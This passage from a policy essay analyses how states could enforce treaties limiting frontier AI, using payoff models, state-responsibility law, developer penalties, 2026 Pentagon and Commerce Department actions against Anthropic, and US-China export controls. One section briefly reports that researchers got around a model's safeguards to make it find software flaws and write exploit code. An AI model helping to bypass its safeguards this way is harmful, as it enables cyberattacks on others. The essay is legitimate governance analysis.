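If W, the value states place on winning, is 1.5 and r is 10%, p must be below 0.74. Aarne and Petrie think quick detection could keep it below that. If W is 2, p must be below 0.56, which leaves much less room for a head start.

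Aarne and Petrie's model assumes that the injured state always matches a breach it detects. The state has no reason to hold back, because in the model losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie admit that this is unrealistic, since governments would probably prefer defeat by a rival to destruction by AI.

Suppose instead that losing is worth 0.5. If only the violator races, it wins, but there is a 10% risk of catastrophe. The injured state then gets 0.45 on average by holding back. If both race, the violator wins 70% of the time. The results depend on how dangerous a race between them is:

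| Risk of catastrophe if both race | Injured state if it matches | Violator if the injured state matches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.72 | 1.08 | Threat is credible but does not deter |
| 30% | 0.56 | 0.84 | Threat is credible and deters |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.60 | Threat would deter but is not credible |

With these invented numbers, the threat works only if the risk is between about 17% and 44%. Below that range, the violator would rather race than comply. Above it, the injured state would rather lose than race, so the violator can cheat without facing a rival.

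The two governments may also disagree about the risk that a race ends in catastrophe. Suppose the violator thinks it is 10% and the injured state thinks it is 30%. The violator fully expects the other state to match its breach but breaks the agreement anyway, because it values the race at 1.08. The injured state then does match, because it values matching at 0.56 and not matching at 0.45. The violator believed the threat and the injured state carried it out, but by the injured state's own estimate, doing so tripled the danger that the agreement was meant to prevent, from 10% to 30%.

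How fast states can match a breach also matters. If the chips only verify compliance, every state can immediately redirect its computing power. This shortens the violator's lead and makes the threat to retaliate in kind more believable, but it could also turn one breach into a sudden race. Aarne and Petrie's alternative is to build the rules into the chips, so that they block forbidden work. That would slow the agreement's collapse, but a state that secretly found a way around the rules could get ahead while its rivals' chips were still restricted.

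The injured states could respond more gradually. They could prepare data centres for larger models without starting training, much as the United States began missile research in 2017 without leaving the INF Treaty. They could easily stop these preparations if the violator returned to compliance, perhaps after accepting more intrusive inspections. Training the models would be harder to reverse, because the developers would still know how to build them even if a government deleted them.

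Preparation pressures the violator only if the violator thinks the training might follow. A government known to fear the technology more than its rival's lead will have trouble convincing anyone that it might go ahead, so it would need a different kind of penalty, such as an economic one.

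## Sanctions on an AI developer

Private companies train most of the leading AI models, so the most direct economic penalty would fall on the company that exceeded a treaty's limit. But the treaty itself binds only the states that join, so each of them has to write the limit into its own law and punish companies that break it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, members must make it a crime for people on their territory to do what the treaty forbids states to do.

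The developer's home state has the most power over it because that state can send officials to the data centre. A state where the developer only sells its services can fine it or close the market to it, but cannot stop it from training a model abroad. In an article for the online magazine Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Each member would stop its own developers from building it, and members could respond to non-members with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation.

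### When a company's breach becomes its state's breach

A member might also fail to stop its own developer. The other members can then take countermeasures against that member only if the state itself has broken international law.

States are not normally responsible for what private companies do. The articles on state responsibility make exceptions when a company exercises government powers, acts on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, or does something the state later adopts as its own. The test for control is strict. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for everything the Contra rebels did in Nicaragua, although it had financed, trained and equipped them. By the same reasoning, buying a developer's models or owning some of its shares would not by itself make Northland responsible for the developer's forbidden training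 run, though Northland would be responsible if its defence ministry had ordered the run.

A treaty can close much of this gap by requiring each state to prevent breaches by its companies. A state that fails to act then breaks the treaty itself, whoever trained the model. Such a duty often requires only reasonable effort. Companies that mine the deep seabed, for example, need a state to sponsor them. In 2011 an international tribunal advised that the sponsoring state is not liable for a company's violation if the state took all necessary and appropriate measures to prevent it. So if Northland passed a good law and inspected its developers properly, it might not be in breach when one of them cheated.

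The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for their national activities in space, even when private companies carry them out. A similar clause in a frontier AI agreement would give governments a strong reason to watch their developers, but some governments might refuse to sign an agreement that included it.

### Five penalties and who pays for them

The penalties a government could use run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive for its own public:

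| Penalty | Who loses service | Can a rival replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Nobody | No replacement needed |
| Halt to one training run | Nobody at first, though the next model arrives later | Yes, if a rival's next model is about as good |
| Loss of public contracts | Government staff and contractors | Yes, but rebuilding their systems can take months |
| Ban on release | People waiting for the new model, who keep the old one | Usually |
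| Withdrawal of a model in use | Everyone who relies on it | Partly, and users have to pay to switch |

If an agency has built its daily work around one model, losing that model may hurt the agency more than waiting for a new one would hurt the public.

### What a fine can deter

A fine brings money into the treasury and leaves the developer's service running. The developer could try to recover the fine by raising prices, but it would risk losing customers to rivals that had not been fined.

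The European Union can already penalize companies that sell AI models in its market. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, for breaking the EU's AI Act. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It does not appear to have used either power by early December. The Act does not cap how capable a model may be, but the EU could use similar penalties to enforce a treaty that did.

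In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing one source, that annualized revenue at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had passed $65 billion. A fine of 3% of that would be about $1.95 billion. The $65 billion is an unaudited projection of recent sales over a full year. The AI Act bases the maximum fine on the previous year's turnover, so the maximum for a fast-growing company could be much lower. If Anthropic's turnover in that year had been $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million.

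Even a $1.95 billion fine is only about 11 days of revenue at the reported rate. If breaking a limit let the developer release a better model early and raised its revenue by 5% for a year, it would take in another $3.25 billion. If 60% of that were profit, the gain would equal the fine, so the developer would come out ahead on average unless it was certain to be fined. A 50% chance of being fined would deter only breaches worth less than $975 million.

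Shareholders may have even more to gain. Anthropic's investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026, so a breach that raised its value by 1% would be worth $9.65 billion to them, nearly five times the fine. A fine of this size could make a developer file its reports on time, but it would probably not stop one that expected to take the lead in AI. Governments could raise the percentage or fine the developer for each day the breach continued, since a fine costs the public little.

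### Stopping a training run

Halting one training run takes away part of what the developer hoped to gain. The developer's current models stay available, and its users may not notice the halt for months. If the developer can use the idle chips to serve customers, their service might improve for a while.

During a halt, the developer loses time while its rivals keep working, and it may also have to pay for chips it cannot use. At a hypothetical rent of $10 million a day, a 60-day halt would cost $600 million if the chips sat idle, and less if they were used for other work. The lost lead could be worth far more, so this penalty is attractive to a government that wants to hurt the developer without hurting the public.

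Only a state with authority over the company or its data centre can order a halt to a training run, and it has to learn of the run before it ends. The company's home government may also fear that the delay will help a foreign competitor. The halt sets the country back less against its competitors if the run broke an agreed limit and the other states enforce the same limit on their own developers.

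### Losing public contracts

The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic shows how a government can hurt itself by dropping a developer. Anthropic, which had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the government had previously used that label only for foreign adversaries.

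Anthropic was insisting on limits that the government did not want and had not broken a safety agreement, so the case provides little evidence about whether a government would punish a developer for ignoring limits. It does show whether a government will give up a service it values.

Claude was the first AI model approved for the military's classified networks, and many of its users did not want to lose it. A Reuters report in Air Force Times (2026) described some officials going back to Microsoft Excel for work that Claude had done, and others delaying the switch in hope of a settlement. The head of one software contractor said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir, which runs the military's Maven system for intelligence and targeting, had to rebuild parts of its software. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* attributed the difficulty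 mainly to retraining people, since engineers can swap the model itself in minutes.

Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to finish the change. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the US military kept using Claude during the war. In September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the work had moved to other models, and that all the work on Maven had moved months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that soldiers much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. But several people told the BBC that the Pentagon was still using Claude around the end of September, including in operations against Iran. On 5 October, more than a month after the deadline, the department announced that it had stopped (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after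 blacklisting company, BBC told*).

Losing the $200 million contract was a weak penalty, because it was worth about 0.3% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the reported rate. The larger threat was that military contractors would have to stop doing business with the company, which could then have lost many private customers.

The courts then limited what the government could do. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down the designation and the wider measures as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and found that the company had not had proper notice or a chance to respond. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under another law by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), that ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems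 and its contractors' defence work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. A state that plans to punish developers under a treaty would do well to define the breach and the hearing procedure in law first, because a court may otherwise cancel the penalty.

### Blocking a release or withdrawing a model

Banning the release of a new model hurts the public less than withdrawing an existing one, because people do not yet rely on the new model. In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request and delayed the public launch, but its customers could still use the older models. However, a release ban does not stop the developer from using the model in its own research, which may be the more dangerous use.

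The harm from withdrawing a model became clear the same month. Anthropic released two new models on 9 June. Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity, while Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, was open to the public. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either one. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The law firm Steptoe explains that US export law treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the country as an export to that person's home country.

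The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. American users lost access although the order did not apply to them. Older Claude models stayed online.

The government's stated reason was national security. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around some of Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software flaws. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including some from its competitors, could do the same things. Anthropic is an interested party, but its account gives the results for each model, so outsiders could check it.

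On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he had lifted the restrictions because Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions if the company broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

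Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so some of the harm to users continued after access returned.

Anthropic had not breached any agreement on frontier AI, though some observers suspected that the administration was punishing it again. The way the restrictions ended is more relevant to enforcing agreements, because Anthropic made promises and the government threatened to bring back a ban that would hurt American users if the company broke them. The threat is easier to believe because the government had just imposed such a ban. Anthropic also had a strong reason to settle. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the risk of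 another shutdown could put investors off.

The episode probably understates the harm a withdrawal would do later in a model's life, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and few businesses could have built much around it. The episode also shows that a government can reduce the harm by ordering the developer to withdraw only the offending model and leave older ones running, and by giving the developer enough notice to cut off only the users the government wants to exclude. But both measures also reduce the developer's loss, because it keeps more of its customers.

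Foreigners had no vote on the decision. Some European lawmakers described the American power to cut off access as a "kill switch" and called for Europe to secure its own AI. A government may find it easier to withdraw a service if many of the users who lose it live abroad, but doing so gives other countries a reason to buy from someone else.

### Whether a leading developer is too important to punish

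If a country depends on one developer for defence or much of its office work, the developer may expect the government to back down. The Pentagon's behaviour offers some support for this. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, Hegseth proposed forcing Anthropic to supply its technology only days before labelling the company a security risk. The judge considered the two positions inconsistent because the first treated the company as essential. The military also went on using Claude through a war.

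The opposing argument is that competition makes every developer replaceable. When Fable 5 went offline, OpenAI's less capable GPT-5.5 was available at half the price per unit of text, according to The Next Web. A month after the shutdown began, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) judged that OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly in the same class as Fable and Mythos. Many businesses did not want the best model anyway. Gizmodo, citing the Financial Times, says Fable 5's adoption was slow after it came back because companies chose cheaper models.

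The harm to users depends on how long the penalty lasts as well as on how good the replacement is. Suppose a business gains €100 a month from a model, net of its price, and would gain €90 from a rival's, but switching costs €30 once. If the government withdraws the first model for a week, the business loses about €25 by waiting and about €32 by switching, so it waits. Over two weeks it loses €50 by waiting and €35 by switching. Over six months it loses €600 by waiting and €90 by switching. Users therefore lose less per day in a long ban than in a short one, because switching to a rival becomes worthwhile. Longer bans also hurt the developer more, because customers who have paid to switch may not come back.

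The Pentagon case fits this pattern. Replacing Claude was slow and unpopular, but the department did it in a little over seven months. A leading developer seems replaceable within months but much less so within days, so governments can give themselves time to switch by announcing a phase-out instead of an immediate ban.

Rivals may even press for the penalty because, like Northland's chair makers, they gain customers when the government shuts out a competitor and are organised enough to lobby. They also have a reason to exaggerate a competitor's breach, so a government should not rely on their evidence alone.

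Competition protects the public from the effects of a ban only if the competitors have kept the agreement. If the three best developers have all exceeded a limit, banning their models would leave users with much worse ones. A country that banned its only leading developer would have to buy from abroad, which its government may consider a security risk. If a developer cheats and gets a year ahead, no rival will have an equal model, so users will lose the most from a ban just when a penalty matters most. A government would find it easier to act early, while the developer's lead is still small.

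### Heavier fines and the decision to join

The United States has so far relied mainly on promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for internal controls and audits but is voluntary. PYMNTS reports that it carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish audit results. Nautilus quotes experts who complained that key terms, such as "alignment", are undefined.

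In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States compares the accord with agreements the official's team negotiated with companies. By law, those agreements had to be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The accord states only that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. The official argues that government lawyers would strike out both words because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise.

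Companies might have been less willing to sign an accord with large fines. A heavier fine makes cheating less attractive, but an honest developer also has to consider that a regulator might fine it by mistake. If q is the chance that a cheat pays the fine F, and h is the chance that an honest developer pays it, then cheating does not pay if

(q − h)·F > G,

where G is the extra profit from cheating. Joining is worthwhile for an honest developer if

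B > h·F,

where B is what it gains from membership, such as access to a market, after paying the costs of compliance. The fine has to be large enough to meet the first condition and small enough to meet the second.

With invented figures of $1 billion for G and $0.6 billion for B, the limits are:

| Chance of fining a cheat | Chance of fining an honest developer | Fine must be above | Fine must be below |
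|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | $2.2 billion | $12 billion |
| 50% | 20% | $3.3 billion | $3 billion |
| 70% | 20% | $2 billion | $3 billion |

In the first row, many fines work, though the $1.95 billion calculated earlier is slightly too small. In the second row, no fine works, because any fine that deters cheating also keeps honest developers away. In the third row, better detection solves the problem, even though it doesn't reduce the number of mistakes.

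This trade-off applies most directly to voluntary accords. Once a state has joined a treaty and passed a law, its developers have to obey it or move abroad. But the state may listen to its developers when deciding whether to join. Governments can also make joining more attractive without lowering the fine, for example by buying AI services only from members.

Sanctions could realistically be imposed by mistake. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report, the June restrictions took its newest models offline over a flaw that added little danger. Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating the severity of ways around a model's safeguards. Severity would depend on how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. A treaty could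 adopt a similar scale for breaches and reserve the heaviest penalties for the most serious ones, so that a developer would not risk losing its main product over a minor fault.

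## Economic sanctions on a state that breaks an AI agreement

If a government refused to punish a developer that broke an AI agreement, or ran the forbidden project itself, the other parties would have to pressure that government. If the violator were the United States or China, that would mean sanctioning one of the world's two largest economies.

### What the United States and China have agreed

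The United States and China have arranged to talk about AI but have not agreed on any limits that sanctions could enforce. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, both governments announced, in almost identical words, a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. VOA (2026) reported that the channel was still not working in mid-November and that the governments relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

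The understanding on military decisions that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November is also vague. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the governments still have to decide which operations it covers and how much human involvement is enough, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. According to a Chinese state media account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. But on the same trip Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported.

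The incident channel could still help enforce a later agreement by giving governments a way to ask about a suspected breach before imposing a sanction. The law of countermeasures normally requires them to ask first.

### What proposed treaties would do to a violator

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, has published a detailed draft agreement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 computing operations. The draft deals with a suspected breach in stages:

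1. The party that suspects a breach notifies the other, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself.
2. If that does not settle the matter, the first party can ask an executive council to investigate. The council can order an inspection, and the host state must admit the inspectors within 24 hours.
3. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions".
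4. Protective actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. Except in an emergency, states should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. Either could apparently block an inspection or a finding against itself, and both also have a veto in the UN Security Council. A state with credible evidence could take protective action without waiting for the council. If China broke the agreement, the United States, like Northland, would therefore have to decide by itself whether to bear the cost of a sanction.

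*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create a 15-member council that decides by majority vote. The other members could outvote a great power accused of breaking the treaty, but they would still bear the economic costs of any sanctions they imposed.

The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids parties to retaliate against measured protective actions, but does not clearly protect the trade restrictions that should be tried first. A violator could apparently impose sanctions in response to a tariff, but could not do so in response to the bombing of its data centre. Extending the protection to economic sanctions would reduce the sanctioning state's expected loss, at least if the violator obeyed that part of the treaty. The articles on disputes and protective actions also do not specify how large a sanction should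 be or who should compensate the people it hurts.

The draft agreement is more effective against a state that withdraws. It allows only parties to own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence, so a state that left would lose its foreign supply of those chips. Canada lost nothing comparable when it left the Kyoto Protocol. The penalty would be weaker against a country that could make its own chips.

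An earlier proposal, made in 2023 by Robert Trager and several co-authors, relies on trade from the start. An international organisation would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than companies, for meeting safety standards. States could then ban imports from uncertified jurisdictions if the goods were made using AI, and refuse to export AI chips to those jurisdictions. Like the ozone treaty's trade ban, these measures would protect members' firms from rivals that avoided the cost of complying with the rules.

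Companies now use AI so widely that a ban on imports made with its help might cover most of what a large economy exports. Customs officers would also struggle to enforce it, because they cannot tell by looking at a lamp, for example, whether AI helped to design it. A ban on only AI services, such as chatbots, would be cheaper and easier to enforce, but it would cost the target much less.

Later proposals would have middle powers, such as Canada, Japan and the members of the EU, open their markets only to states that show restraint in AI. Suppose a violator would gain €30 billion from a breach and lose €5 billion for each country that shut out its companies. Deterring it would take at least seven countries. If ten make the threat, any one of them could keep buying the violator's services, knowing that the other nine are enough. But if four countries reason this way, only six remain, which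 is too few to deter the violator.

Other writers stress the legal case for an agreement, or each side's own interest in one. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that warnings from the heads of technology companies make international legal work urgent. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If so, a fairly small penalty might be enough to keep them to an agreement. But a government can prefer mutual restraint to a race and still do better by cheating in secret, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Inspection is therefore important, and Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier AI.

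### Comparing what a sender could withhold

Suppose China broke an agreement and the United States responded. Its main options would be:

| Withheld from China | American loss | Chinese loss | Substitutes | Likely counter-sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Small at present | Slower growth in computing power | Chinese chips, smuggled chips, chips rented abroad | Limits on mineral exports |
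| Chip-making equipment | Large for the companies that make it | Fewer and less advanced Chinese chips, after a delay | Existing machines, Chinese tools for older designs | Limits on mineral exports |
| Cloud and model access | Small, with more of the loss in other countries | Immediate loss of rented computing power | Chinese data centres and models | Bans on American software |
| Access to the American market | Higher prices and lost exports | Lost sales in many industries | Buyers in other countries | Tariffs on American goods |
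| Finance | Very large if it stopped most payments | Trouble paying for imports and raising money | Payments in yuan, Chinese lenders | Seizure of American firms' assets in China |

#### Chips

American chipmakers used to have much more to lose. In the year to January 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, earned $17.1 billion in China and Hong Kong, or 13% of its revenue. That April the US government began to require a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The company took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips it could no longer sell, and expected to lose $8 billion of sales in the following quarter.

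Nvidia has since grown quickly without relying on China. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. It expects $130 billion in the next quarter, assuming no revenue from data-centre computing chips sold to China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

If China still provided 13% of Nvidia's revenue, a complete ban would put about $15 billion a quarter at risk, though the loss would be smaller if other customers bought the chips instead. But Nvidia has almost no Chinese sales left, so a ban would cost it very little.

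China can still buy the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, under licence. When Trump approved these sales in December 2025, he said the US government would receive 25% of the proceeds, so a ban would also cost the treasury money. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while China built up its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said China was probably many years behind. If he is right, Chinese developers would benefit from more American chips, but the United States cannot punish China by withholding chips it has already chosen not to buy.

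#### Chip-making equipment

A ban on equipment would cost the sender more. In 2024 China accounted for about 36% of sales at ASML, a Dutch company that makes machines for printing circuits on chips, and 37% at Applied Materials, an American chip-equipment maker. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China, but Chinese factories buy many older models.

Chinese factories could keep using the machines they already have, so a ban on new ones would reduce chip production only gradually. The machines need spare parts and servicing. Withholding these would hurt China sooner and would probably cost the sanctioning state less in lost sales.

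#### Cloud and model access

Chinese companies can also use advanced chips by renting them in other countries. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this. Suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed, and that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also covers companies that train models on a Chinese firm's behalf, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

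The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the limit in the BIS rule equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. At half their top speed, 750 H100s would take about a month to reach the 10^24 operations that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow. The rule would be too loose to enforce that agreement, because the agreement would also put any group of more than 16 such chips under monitoring.

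Much of the rule's cost falls outside the United States. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) says the rule will hurt Chinese companies that train models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. The owners of those data centres will lose business unless they can rent the chips to somebody else. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, which would make American buyers pay part of the cost of enforcement.

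Smuggling limits what any of these controls can achieve. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China.

Withholding access to American AI models would put less pressure on China, because OpenAI and Anthropic already exclude China from their services and Chinese developers publish capable models that anyone can download. The threat would be much stronger against a country whose businesses used American models every day, as European worries about a "kill switch" suggest.

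#### Markets and finance

The United States could restrict imports of Chinese goods in general. This would put pressure on exporters far outside the AI industry who had nothing to do with the breach, and they might lobby their government to comply. But American consumers and manufacturers would also pay higher prices, as they did under the tariffs of 2025.

Financial sanctions range from freezing one developer's assets to cutting China's banks off from payments in dollars. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and barred several Russian banks from the main international system for payment messages. Doing the same to China would be much more expensive, because American importers could struggle to pay for Chinese goods, and other governments might move their reserves out of dollars for fear of similar sanctions.

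A narrower ban on investing in Chinese AI developers would cost American savers little. However, the United States has restricted such investment since January 2025, and Chinese developers can raise money at home.

### How existing controls change the threat

The American chip controls apply to China whether or not it keeps an AI agreement, so they do not by themselves give it a reason to comply. If the controls have already cost American firms most of their chip sales to China, a later threat to cut sales further is more credible because those firms would lose less money, but it also deters less because there is less left to withhold.

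Suppose ending all trade in some technology would cost the United States $40 billion a year and China $60 billion. The United States is willing to lose up to $20 billion to punish a breach, and China would gain $24 billion from one. If both losses shrink in proportion to the trade that remains, the threat changes as follows:

| Share of trade still open | American loss | Chinese loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
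| 100% | $40 billion | $60 billion | Would deter but is not credible |
| 45% | $18 billion | $27 billion | Credible and deters |
| 10% | $4 billion | $6 billion | Credible but does not deter |

With these invented numbers, the threat works only if between 40% and 50% of the trade is still open. AI chips now look most like the bottom row. Equipment is further up because its makers still sell a lot in China.

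The losses need not shrink at the same rate. To keep a useful threat, a sender should keep selling things that earn it little but that the target would find hard to replace. Spare parts for chip-making machines may fit this description better than new machines.

With tariffs, by contrast, each increase usually costs the importing country more than the last. In the lamp example, Northland lost €20 million from the purchases that a 20% tariff stopped. Raising the tariff to 40% might stop another 2 million purchases, but households valued these lamps at an average of €30 above the import price, so Northland would lose €60 million more. Southland's makers would lose €40 million in profit from each increase. American tariffs on Chinese goods already averaged 47% after the Busan truce, so raising them further would be an expensive way to punish China.

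Wiblin argues in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that stronger export controls would improve the American position in negotiations for an AI treaty. This is plausible, since the United States could offer to relax the controls if China agreed to limits. Once Chinese companies relied on the restored supply, the United States could threaten to cut it off again. But American chipmakers might lobby against doing so after a breach, to protect their Chinese sales.

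Relaxing the controls on sales would also leave China with chips that it could use to cheat. If Chinese companies bought 100,000 chips a year for three years and the United States then stopped the sales, the companies would still have 300,000 chips. If they had rented 300,000 chips in Malaysia instead, they could lose access to all of them within days. The data centre's operator could also check what they were training.

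Rented computing power is therefore better suited to enforcing an agreement, although Chinese developers would keep any models they had already trained. The November rule restricts large rentals but lets the Commerce Department approve them case by case. The United States could offer licences for monitored data centres as a reward for compliance and withdraw them after a breach. China might refuse to depend on these licences, just as its companies are ordering few H200s.

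### If the United States broke the agreement

China has given up some of its leverage by buying so few American chips. Nvidia's forecast already excludes sales of data-centre computing chips there, so a threat to stop buying them would do the company little harm. American AI developers also earn little in China, so the Chinese government can't easily hurt the companies most likely to exceed a limit.

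China's controls on minerals are a stronger threat because they can stop production in other countries at little cost to China. It could also restrict American companies with large Chinese sales, such as Apple and Tesla. But both companies provide many jobs in China, directly or through suppliers, so restricting them would hurt China too. The restrictions would also work only if these companies could persuade the American government to rein in a different industry.

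### States that control one link in chip production

A few smaller states could seriously harm the United States or China without general trade sanctions. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make much of the fast memory that AI chips need.

When a state bans exports, the target can lose far more than the seller. ASML's sales in all of 2024 were about €28 billion, while Nvidia expects $130 billion in a single quarter from chips that other companies make with ASML's machines. An export ban can also require fewer countries to cooperate. Ten middle powers might have to close their markets to deter a violator, but the Netherlands alone could stop sales of ASML's most advanced machines.

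Whether the threat is credible depends on which product the state controls and how much it relies on the target:

- The Netherlands could withhold machines for which no country has a substitute. But ASML's machines contain American parts, so the United States could stop their production in return, and the Netherlands also relies on American military protection.
- Taiwan could do more immediate damage by withholding the chips themselves. But about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue in 2025 came from North American customers, and Taiwan needs American weapons to defend itself against China.
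- South Korea has a weaker hold on the United States because the American company Micron also makes fast memory. It could put more pressure on China, but Samsung and SK Hynix have large factories there that the Chinese government could restrict.

These states would take most of the risk, while every party to the agreement would benefit. The other parties could reduce the risk by promising to compensate these states for lost sales and to respond together if the violator retaliated.

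In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan and South Korea, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. VOA reports that the declaration calls for coordinated action against economic coercion and commits the signatories to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. China responded by criticising closed and exclusive groups. Such a group could eventually support a member that withholds a vital product to enforce an AI agreement, but neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan signed. The United States leads the group and would be unlikely to let its partners use it against an American breach.

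## When an economic penalty comes too late to stop an AI breach

A government may be willing to impose a sanction and still gain nothing, because the sanction works too slowly. If Northland's tariff brings its insurers back after three years, it ends a loss that would otherwise have continued. But if a state finishes training a forbidden AI model before the sanction starts to hurt, complying three years later may restore very little.

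In the earlier example, a three-year sanction cost the sender 27.1, which it hoped to recover through later compliance. If that compliance is worth nothing, the sender can recover the cost only by deterring other breaches. Each treaty partner that was watching added 3 to the sanction's value, so the sender would now need ten such partners instead of three.

An AI agreement may not have ten members capable of a serious breach. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of models from China, the next closest state. But a single potential violator would be enough if another breach would harm the sender ten times as much as in the example.

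A sanction that comes too late to reverse a breach still hurts the violator, so the prospect of one could deter the breach. Credibility is again a problem, because the sender would have little left to gain by carrying out the threat.

### How quickly a sanction would have to work

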